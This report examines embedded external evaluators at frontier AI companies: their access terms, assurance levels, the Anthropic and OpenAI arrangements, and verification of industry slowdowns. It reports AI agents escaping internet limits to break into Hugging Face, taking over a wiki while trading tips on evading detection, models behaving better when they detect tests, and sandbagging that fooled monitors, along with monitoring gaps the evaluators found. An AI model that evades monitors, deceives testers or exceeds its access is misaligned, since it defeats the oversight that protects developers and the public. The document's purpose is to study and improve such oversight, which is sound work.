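# External evaluators inside AI companies: access, information, incentives and power over safety decisions

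## What external evaluators do, and which decisions are at issue

An external evaluator is a person or organisation outside an AI company that examines the company's models, systems or safety practices. Some evaluators are nonprofits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies how far AI systems can act on their own, and SecureBio, which tests models' abilities in biology. Others are firms or government bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimated that there are a few dozen such organisations worldwide in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Until 2026, evaluators mostly tested models that developers gave them shortly before release and reported what the models could do. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies,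 with access like that of employees.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are frontier AI developers. They train general-purpose models that are among the most capable in existence, as do Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. These companies largely decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to train, use or sell, and they have written down some of their rules for deciding.

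### Safety frameworks and risk reports

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Usually, the developer names a dangerous ability in advance, such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, and commits to having stronger protections in place once a model reaches a stated threshold. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes Anthropic's policy this way.

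A risk report is the developer's written case, with evidence, that the risk from its models is acceptable. Developers also publish a system card or model card with a new model, giving its test results. These documents can run to hundreds of pages. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has conceded their weak point: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

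The developer also writes the framework, interprets it and can rewrite it, as Anthropic did in 2026. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, the new version dropped the principle that the company would not build what it could not confidently make safe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a separate "frontier compliance framework", which supplements the policy, has no binding provisions on models that the company uses internally. The frameworks also leave much about external evaluation to the developer's discretion. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for it "as appropriate" and OpenAI "when available and feasible".

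### The decisions, in the order a model meets them

An internal safety decision is a developer's choice, based on risk, to start, continue, limit or stop the training, internal use or release of a model. Developers make a series of these decisions for a single model.

It begins with the training run, the long computation that produces the model. The developer has to decide whether to start, and then, as it saves and tests intermediate versions (checkpoints), whether to go on. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some model work after finding that its coming model Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) set this against the position of Anthropic, which had insisted days earlier that its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. By 2 September Anthropic too had paused some training, after its agents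 had hacked outside systems, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. (An agent is a model that acts through software tools and does not merely answer questions.)

The next stage is internal use, when the developer puts the model to work in its own research and operations, often before anyone outside has seen it. The developer decides, among other things, which systems the model may touch, whether it can reach the internet and who watches it. Charnock and colleagues note that developers increasingly give their most capable models safety-critical tasks and use them to automate parts of AI research itself. A model can do harm at this stage without being released, so an evaluation timed to the release date can come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on internet access during an internal test and broke into the production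 systems of Hugging Face, a public repository for AI models.

The developer must also judge whether the model's test scores mean that it has crossed a capability threshold in the developer's framework. When OpenAI launched gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make it up) anyone can download, it had to judge whether a malicious user could retrain the model to reach the level that its Preparedness Framework calls "High" in biology or cyberattack. OpenAI retrained the model itself to estimate the worst case, and had outsiders review the method over several weeks. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company changed the procedure on their advice, recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained why it did not adopt the others. OpenAI still made the final judgment about whether the model could reach "High".

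If a model has or may have crossed a threshold, the next decision is whether the safeguards are sufficient. For the public product, these are mostly measures against misuse, such as training the model to refuse requests for help with hacking. For internal use, they are monitoring that flags harmful behaviour by agents, people who review the flags, and restrictions that agents cannot bypass. A developer could have good safeguards for one use and poor ones for the other.

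Outside tests have most often informed decisions about release. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before release. Besides approving or withholding a model, a developer can postpone its release or release a version that declines certain tasks for the general public.

Finally, a company may have to respond to an incident at any stage. Someone must decide whether to shut a system down, whether to suspend training and whom to tell. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes two incidents at OpenAI. The company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but it had not disclosed an earlier episode in which its agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and traded tips there on evading restrictions and detection. Outside researchers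 later uncovered that episode. Not disclosing it was also a safety decision, and no test of a model could have revealed that decision.

### Testing a model and examining the company

Evaluators usually work through an API, which lets them send inputs to a model on the developer's computers and receive its outputs. OpenAI divides its work with outsiders into three kinds. In independent evaluations, outside teams apply their own methods to an early version of a model. In methodology reviews, such as the one for gpt-oss, they critique the developer's methods and evidence. In expert probing, specialists try realistic tasks from their own field and rate how much the model helped.

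For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, some external evaluators tested versions with and without safety measures to see the model's underlying ability. Several others could read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it produces while working on a problem, to look for signs of scheming or deliberate underperformance.

Evaluators often have little time, though. NPR reports that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for SecureBio to examine Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. It is also hard to learn much "outside of the specific settings" of a test, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR. Models are also getting better at noticing when they are being tested, and may behave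 differently when they do. Even so, Conrad Stosz, who chairs the industry group AI Evaluator Forum, considers evaluation results some of the best available evidence on model safety.

More time and better tests would help evaluators learn what a model can do, but not whether staff overruled a warning about it. Suppose a developer's monitoring system flags an agent for trying to get around its restrictions. An engineer wants to suspend the agent, but a manager with a deadline decides it is a false alarm and lets the agent continue. An evaluator could put a thousand questions to the same model without discovering this, because the exchange between the engineer and the manager left no trace in the model. The evaluator would need the agent's logs, the record of who closed the flag and why, and a conversation with the engineer.

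An embedded assessment is meant to supply these things. External evaluators, usually working in the developer's offices, use internal infrastructure such as monitoring systems and training environments, interview and meet with staff, and read internal documents such as incident reports. The companies call this employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues define it as access comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments or of senior alignment researchers, who try to make models pursue the aims their developers intend.

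Testing still matters. In the example, the manager may have been right, and even an evaluator who has read the whole correspondence needs to find out whether the agent's behaviour was dangerous. That takes technical skill and often an experiment on the model.

### How the idea reached the companies

The first evaluators to see unreleased frontier models had no say in decisions about them. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI gave access to ARC Evals, which later became METR, and Anthropic did the same with Claude. The team concluded that the versions it tested did not have the dangerous capabilities it was looking for. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, noted at the time that it was unclear what a developer should do if an evaluator did find dangerous capabilities.

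METR objected when people began to call it an auditor. "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude," it wrote. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight, because it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally committed to considering its findings when deciding on release. METR also said its access was too narrow for a proper evaluation. With GPT-4, it could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks), and it never saw the final version, which had improvements in areas relevant to the risk under study. METR said it would welcome formal arrangements and access commitments for third-party evaluators but did not yet have any.

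For some years the debate focused on testing models. In June 2026 Amodei was still calling for compulsory tests by qualified third parties in four areas (cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research), with a government agency able to block a model that failed. He compared this to inspecting aircraft before they fly, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. By then METR had spent three weeks inside Anthropic on a first pilot assessment. A second pilot, at OpenAI, followed the Hugging Face break-in.

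In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps. The first was for every frontier developer to grant "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", and he named METR as an example. He wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now" and called on governments to require it of the other developers. The second step was coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third was coordination between governments, including authoritarian ones.

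He asked the evaluators to verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes a later passage in which he said that they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". His post on X, reproduced in The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026), used slightly stronger words than the essay's summary, promising "permanent, employee-level access to our systems". Nolan adds that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control. The evaluators could therefore inspect and report, but their three tasks do not include delaying or forbidding a decision.

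Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered the same day. In a post quoted in Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, he wrote that independent evaluators with employee-like access were "a great idea, and we will do the same". He said more information would follow soon. The one-sentence pledge clearly covers employee-like access, but Altman didn't say whether "the same" also meant a permanent presence and free publication. OpenAI did say days later that assessors should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

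Several kinds of arrangement followed within ten weeks. Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes external assessment. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed these agreements but judged that they fell short of what Altman had promised.

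Others objected to the basis of the whole plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) listed embedded evaluators among five principles for a law on frontier AI.

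## The argument for letting outsiders examine internal safety decisions

The case for embedded evaluators has four premises:

1. Serious risks from frontier AI depend on a developer's internal systems and choices.
2. The public cannot check the developer's own account of them.
3. Outsiders with enough access could check it.
4. What they found would change what the developer does.

If all four are true, developers have good reason to let outsiders examine their safety decisions, and governments have good reason to require it. The argument needs every premise. Evaluators who could not tell a good safety decision from a bad one would waste time and money. If developers ignored what evaluators found, people outside would know more about the danger without being any safer. A separate argument is that a company may be willing to slow down only if it can confirm that its rivals are slowing down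 too.

### Risks inside the company

In their September 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues claim five benefits for embedded assessment. The most directly relevant to internal risk is that evaluators can examine the developer's own infrastructure. During its pilot at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single environment variable (a setting that programs read when they run) made the company's software misclassify the activity of internal agents, so that monitoring was much less likely to cover it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Outsiders remotely testing a copy built by the developer would struggle to confirm that it matched the original systems, which change all the time.

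The other four benefits are more practical. Evaluators on site can work with sensitive material without the developer sending access credentials over the internet, where an intruder might steal them. They can compare what the company tells them with what they observe, and follow up new questions more easily. They can find weaknesses before these cause an incident, and test the fixes under working conditions. If an incident happens, they can start investigating sooner because they already know the systems and have agreed the terms of access. The developer may also save money. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". However, the paper relies on two short pilots and on comparisons with other industries.

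Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that oversight should focus on the company rather than on individual models. He says it is very hard to reduce frontier safety to questions about single models, because many of the worst risks come from decisions such as how to set up a training run. He compares AI developers to people launching New Year's fireworks from their bare hands, and says that after inspecting the rockets for a while, somebody has to check how drunk the person holding them is. He also notes that a week after GPT-6 Astra became available to users, OpenAI revealed that it was already using a better model internally. Tests of Astra could not have covered that model.

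Some risks depend much less on what happens inside the company. Outsiders can test through an API whether the public version of a chatbot will help with a cyberattack, and if a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can study it. Researchers can look for harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots among users. The premise that risk depends on what happens inside is most convincing for internal use of models and for decisions made during training. For finished products, an embedded evaluator mainly adds depth to what outsiders can already do.

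### Why publishing more would not be enough

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says developers should publish more, but argues that transparency alone cannot justify trust in a frontier developer, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test, or enough detail to tell whether the company softened or withheld an unwelcome result.

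They expect non-public information to matter more over time, for four reasons. Developers may keep dangerous systems for internal use, or sell versions with fewer guardrails only to certain customers. Criminals and states already misuse AI, so developers withhold details that could help them, including some of the developers' own thinking about biological and chemical weapons. As systems come to combine several interacting models, the final output reveals less about how the system produced it. More capable models may also deliberately deceive people or underperform on tests.

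Anthropic gives similar reasons for withholding information. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company says some information would help malicious actors and that details of its training and computing power are trade secrets.

People outside a company cannot distinguish justified secrecy from concealment. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes AI governance as partly an information problem and cites the tobacco companies, which for about fifty years hid evidence that their products were harmful. Outside researchers could uncover the German wiki episode, which OpenAI had kept quiet, because it happened on someone else's website. They would have been much less likely to discover one confined to OpenAI's own network.

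Outsiders can still learn some things by reading a company's published policies carefully. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels, which are sets of protections for increasingly dangerous models, by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under level-three protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* compared the published policies and reported that the company had not kept the promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did set capability thresholds for level four. The main version history did not mention the dropped promise, although a linked document showing the edits discussed it. A journalist could therefore check whether Anthropic had changed its rules, but not its statement that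 it had "ruled out" a need for level-four protections, because that judgment rested on the company's own evaluations.

### Whether evaluators could tell

Access does little for evaluators who lack the methods to judge what they see. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found it immature. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems, varied in quality. Some had leaked into training data, and it was often doubtful whether benchmarks measured what they were meant to. When evaluators attacked a system to find its weaknesses, the results depended on their skill.

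Test results are harder to trust when models recognise that they are being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that Anthropic and two outside organisations found that the model often identified evaluations as tests and then behaved unusually well. In about 13% of cases it said it was being tested or refused to answer. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the model's internal representations of fake or suspicious content, its misaligned behaviour sometimes increased. The model was still at least as well aligned as its predecessors, but Anthropic could not rule out that its low rate of deception in tests was partly due to recognising them as tests. Charnock and colleagues cite a more worrying result from OpenAI, which found that Astra, when prompted to, could deliberately underperform in ways that even monitors designed to detect this missed.

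These findings partly favour deeper access. Anthropic's researchers could measure the effect of test awareness only by altering the model's internal workings, which an ordinary API does not allow. Embedded evaluators can also read logs of agents' everyday work outside tests. But a model that can hide its abilities from the developer's best monitors might well hide them from external evaluators too.

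The teams are also small. METR has six employees at Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Krell was commenting from outside, for the trade press, but people who want evaluators to have more power share his concern. Leicht thinks METR comes closest to being able to do the whole job, and says the field is "not quite an ecosystem yet".

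He believes official recognition would help evaluators recruit, and Charnock and colleagues expect growing demand to increase evaluators' capacity. Neither will help much in the short run. A better reply is that a small team can be useful without examining everything. Any hole it finds in the monitoring is real, however much the team left unexamined. But it cannot infer from a few clean samples that the rest is sound.

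Brundage and colleagues build this limit into a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, evaluators rely heavily on information from the company. They could rule out important deception by the company only at the highest. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level one and consider levels three and four not yet feasible. By this scale, outsiders with access can already find some of a company's problems, but they cannot certify that it is safe or that it has told them the truth.

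### Whether findings change what the developer does

There is some evidence that developers act on what evaluators tell them. METR found a bug at Anthropic that left calls to subagents (helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work) unmonitored, and the company fixed it in less than 24 hours. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers addressed before releasing their models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that expecting a review may lead a developer to invest in safeguards earlier. But these examples are all repairs, which usually cost much less than postponing a launch. None shows a developer giving up a release or stopping a training run because an evaluator objected.

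Voluntary review is open to the charge that it is public relations. On this view, a company announces that it has invited a respected evaluator and benefits from the evaluator's reputation, while its executives make the same decisions as before. Much of the support for this charge comes from people who favour external review. Charnock and colleagues warn that the public may get a "false sense of security" if it learns only that a review took place, and that developers who choose the timing may commission reviews when they expect good results. Anderljung and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, whose auditors failed to report continuing fraud, partly because they were not independent of its management. Leicht says that access is "no system of governance" when it depends entirely on the developer's goodwill.

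The companies' behaviour has given critics more reason to be suspicious. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and both had sought significant control over what those evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

The same article contains part of the reply. Under the terms Anthropic announced in October 2026, it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them. A company that wanted only praise would have little reason to accept these terms. It also wouldn't have much reason to ask for a law requiring embedded evaluators everywhere, as Amodei has done, because it would then get no credit for volunteering. However, such a law would cost Anthropic's rivals more than a company that already complies, which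 weakens this second point.

Amodei also thinks that a good reputation can itself change behaviour, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he claims that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise the practice because they want the job. His bigger objection is that Anthropic's best practice is "still woefully inadequate" and that its effort to stay in front encourages others to race towards more powerful AI. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

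Voluntary review can put careful companies at a disadvantage. They pay for it and risk embarrassing findings, while a rival that lets nobody in can make similar safety claims at less expense. This is why Brundage and colleagues want wide participation. The argument also assumes that findings change what companies do. So far, there is evidence of this for inexpensive fixes, but little for decisions that require a larger sacrifice. A much better test would be a finding that made a company give up something it badly wanted, such as a launch date.

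### Checking that rivals slow down too

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and each new capability could help justify the share price.

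Anthropic has argued that a real pause would require "that each can verify that the others have actually stopped", as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down.

In this example with invented numbers, two companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. Each cell gives A's payoff over three months, then B's.

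| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had slowed.

Now suppose they agree to slow down, with no end date, and each warns that it will start racing again if it learns that the other has cheated. The warning is believable, because once A races, B also does better by racing. A company that keeps the agreement gets 3 in each quarter, or 12 over a year. If A cheats and B doesn't find out all year, A gets 4 in each quarter, or 16, so it does better by cheating. But if evaluators inside A report the breach after one quarter, A gets 4 and then 1 in each of the remaining three quarters, for a total of 7, which is less than it would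 get by keeping the agreement. The evaluators have to be reasonably quick, because if they need three quarters to discover the breach, A gets 13 and again does better by cheating.

Verification shortens the time a company can profit from cheating, but it doesn't change any number in the table. The evaluators impose no penalty themselves, and the agreement holds only because B will act on their report. If one quarter alone in the lead were worth 10 instead of 4, perhaps because models had begun to build much better successors, A would get 13 by cheating even with quarterly reports.

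Verification can achieve more if the companies prefer a joint slowdown to winning alone. If racing alone is worth only 2, each company wants to slow down when the other does and race when the other races. A then lacks only confidence about what B is doing, which evaluators can supply. Altman has said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", but a rival cannot tell from such a statement whether he would prefer a joint slowdown to winning alone.

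The companies would also have to agree on what counts as slowing down. According to Outlook India, Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Anyone can see whether a company has released a model, but under Musk's version companies could keep racing to develop more capable models internally. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could check limits on the computing power used for training and on the use of AI to speed up AI research. The evaluators would need internal records and access to the engineers who apply the limits.

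Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support. An agreement between American companies would also leave out their Chinese competitors. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. Even if this is right, American companies could not check how fast Chinese companies were moving unless the Chinese companies also let evaluators in.

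## Degrees of access, and how secrets are protected

An evaluator can work in a developer's office for months and still see very little. Its access depends on which systems it can use, whom it can question, which documents it can read and how much time it has. A developer may be generous with one and strict with another, so two agreements that promise "deep access" can allow quite different inquiries.

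Access to systems varies the most. With the least access, an evaluator can only send prompts to a finished model. With more, it can query checkpoints from the middle of training, read the model's chain of thought or study the source code. With the most, it can work in the developer's own sandboxes (closed-off environments where agents run) and try to get an agent past the monitor the company actually uses.

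Access to people can mean interviews, questionnaires and demonstrations, or a place in staff meetings and messaging channels. In a meeting, an evaluator may hear about a problem it wouldn't have known to ask about in an interview.

Documents such as test results and incident reports are often hard to interpret without help from the people who wrote them, but the evaluator needs the documents to check what staff say.

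Time covers both how long an assessment lasts and when it happens. An assessment can have a fixed end, run until the evaluators have finished, or continue indefinitely. It may happen when the developer chooses, on a timetable, after an incident, or when the evaluators decide to arrive unannounced. If a company replaces its monitoring software after the evaluators leave, their findings go out of date. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with targeted investigations after serious incidents.

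### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which differ in how much evaluators take on trust. At AAL-1, evaluators mainly examine a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, they take still fewer assumptions for granted, and only AAL-4 rules out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

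Suppose a developer claims that a person reviews every serious flag from its monitor. At AAL-1, evaluators might test the monitor but accept the company's list of flags as complete. At AAL-2, they might draw their own sample from the logs and interview the reviewers about their workload. At AAL-3, they might also check whether the logs cover every system that runs agents. At AAL-4, they would have to rule out that the company had altered the logs or was running agents on undisclosed computers. That would probably require an account of all the company's computing hardware, which helps explain why Brundage and colleagues consider the two highest levels infeasible for now.

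How much access evaluators need therefore depends on the claim they are checking. Brundage and colleagues say that evaluators should have access to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff in proportion to the audit's scope and the level of assurance it aims for. They also want each conclusion to state its assumptions and to stop applying when one of them fails. For example, if a company moves its agents to new infrastructure, a favourable finding about the old monitor should no longer count.

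### Access parity

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, use their definition of employee-like access to set a rule that evaluators should have as much access as comparable staff. If evaluators ask for more, the developer should provide it or give them a specific reason for refusing.

An agreement that gives evaluators the same access as comparable employees stays current when the company's systems change, whereas one that lists five databases is out of date once the staff start using a sixth. Under parity, the evaluator can ask whether an employee in the corresponding job can open the new database, and the company has to answer yes or no. METR proposed a similar standard in October 2026. According to Mother Jones, it wrote that independent experiments should ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, comparable to that of an employee studying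 similar questions.

Parity can still leave evaluators with too little access, because companies restrict their own employees. A developer that keeps its risk team away from the details of a training run could keep evaluators away from them too, and an evaluator investigating whether managers ignored the risk team may need to see more than the team did. The duty to give reasons helps because the evaluator can ask for the additional material and test the company's grounds for refusing it. Specific reasons are easier to test than a claim of "intellectual property", which could cover almost anything. If the company says that a file contains the design of an unreleased chip, for example, the evaluator can examine that reason and perhaps get the file with the design removed.

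### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has three tiers of access for outsiders, and METR's team is in the highest. On 15 October 2026, the company announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and internal tools and systems broadly comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams, CNA reported. These terms come close to the parity rule, at least on systems. Amodei promised a permanent arrangement, so METR's staff should have time to follow a problem from one model to the next.

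OpenAI took a different approach in November, when it announced separate agreements with METR and three other organisations, each with its own task, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research studies whether models scheme against the people who control them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies model behaviour, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. OpenAI promised the organisations "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

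Apollo Research has the longest stated assignment. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control. They will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI limits the access to agreed claims, models and periods. The company may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or would create a security risk, or if it needs to protect the information as intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

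Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by a trick instead of doing the task). They can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. If the two sides disagree about access, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

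METR's assignment covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, quoted by Zvi, that this assignment was "less expansive" than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. A wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further agreement about its scope.

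| Assessment | Scope and length | Systems and documents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices; ongoing | Internal tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams | Six METR staff with office space at the company |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four questions about subversion; four months | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, reasoning traces and rewards, monitoring systems and flags | Employees whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest names |
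| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records for that run | Contact with staff, according to OpenAI |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests; six weeks | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with raw chains of thought; selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | Researchers whom OpenAI makes available to provide context |
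| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, which Goodfire analyses with its own platform | OpenAI's researchers, who are the main audience for its findings |

Unlike the others, Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's researchers improve their models, though it will also publish some findings. Zvi thinks this looks much like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but the public learns less from it about whether OpenAI makes its decisions properly.

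### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

Transluce has said outright that its own access is not comparable to the "employee-like access" of Altman's September pledge.

Many of the critics' complaints concern access to OpenAI's staff and their messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read staff messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. An employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and could not read their messages would find it hard to do an ordinary job at the company.

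Critics also object to the scope of the work. Zvi points out that none of the four assignments includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main function. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI later fired, had been its technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He argued that embedded auditing fails if the company hires auditors "to do a specific job", and called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled seeing auditors bargain with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He had asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

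In early December Alex Meinke, head of research at the evaluator Apollo, joined the critics. He wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the whole assessment as part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). If so, Apollo could hardly answer its question about internal use. Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

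Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said that evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with the transcripts, the monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions publicly while talks continued. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so it is hard to tell whether the limits on Apollo's access are fixed or still negotiable.

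There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's approach. No standard for embedded assessments exists yet, as the company told Boise State Public Radio, and it says it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the tools and models it is sharing as some of the most sensitive its researchers use. Evaluators cannot unlearn a secret, so a company has good reason to start with a narrow agreement and widen it later. Few employees have access to everything either, and evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Four specialist teams may also find more in their own fields than one general team would.

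Under the parity rule, OpenAI's offer of access to systems is substantial, because an alignment researcher working on one training run might use much the same checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. Its offer of access to people falls well short, because such a researcher would not normally need permission to talk to a colleague about work. The short, fixed assignments are also unlike employment. OpenAI has therefore not yet given evaluators the access Altman promised, although he set no date for it.

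OpenAI's next agreements will show whether it has abandoned the promise. Transluce and OpenAI plan a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect model release decisions. If OpenAI goes ahead with the assessment and removes the restrictions on conversations, its description of November's terms as a "first phase" will look fair. If the next pilots have the same limits, Korbak's interpretation will be much more convincing.

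### Restrictions on people and places

Developers have secrets worth protecting. A competitor could save months of work by learning how a company trains its models, and someone who stole a model's weights could run it without the company's safeguards. Evaluators may also come across customers' data or methods for getting around security controls. Most protections against these leaks also make evaluators' work harder.

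The most common protection is to have evaluators work on company devices. METR uses Anthropic's devices, while Transluce and Apollo use OpenAI's. The developer can then prevent anyone from copying files to an outside computer, and a hacker who breaks into the evaluator's own network will not find them there. But evaluators may be unable to use their own software, though Transluce negotiated the right to use some of its own tools. The company could also monitor which records evaluators open, and they may lose their evidence if it ends the agreement.

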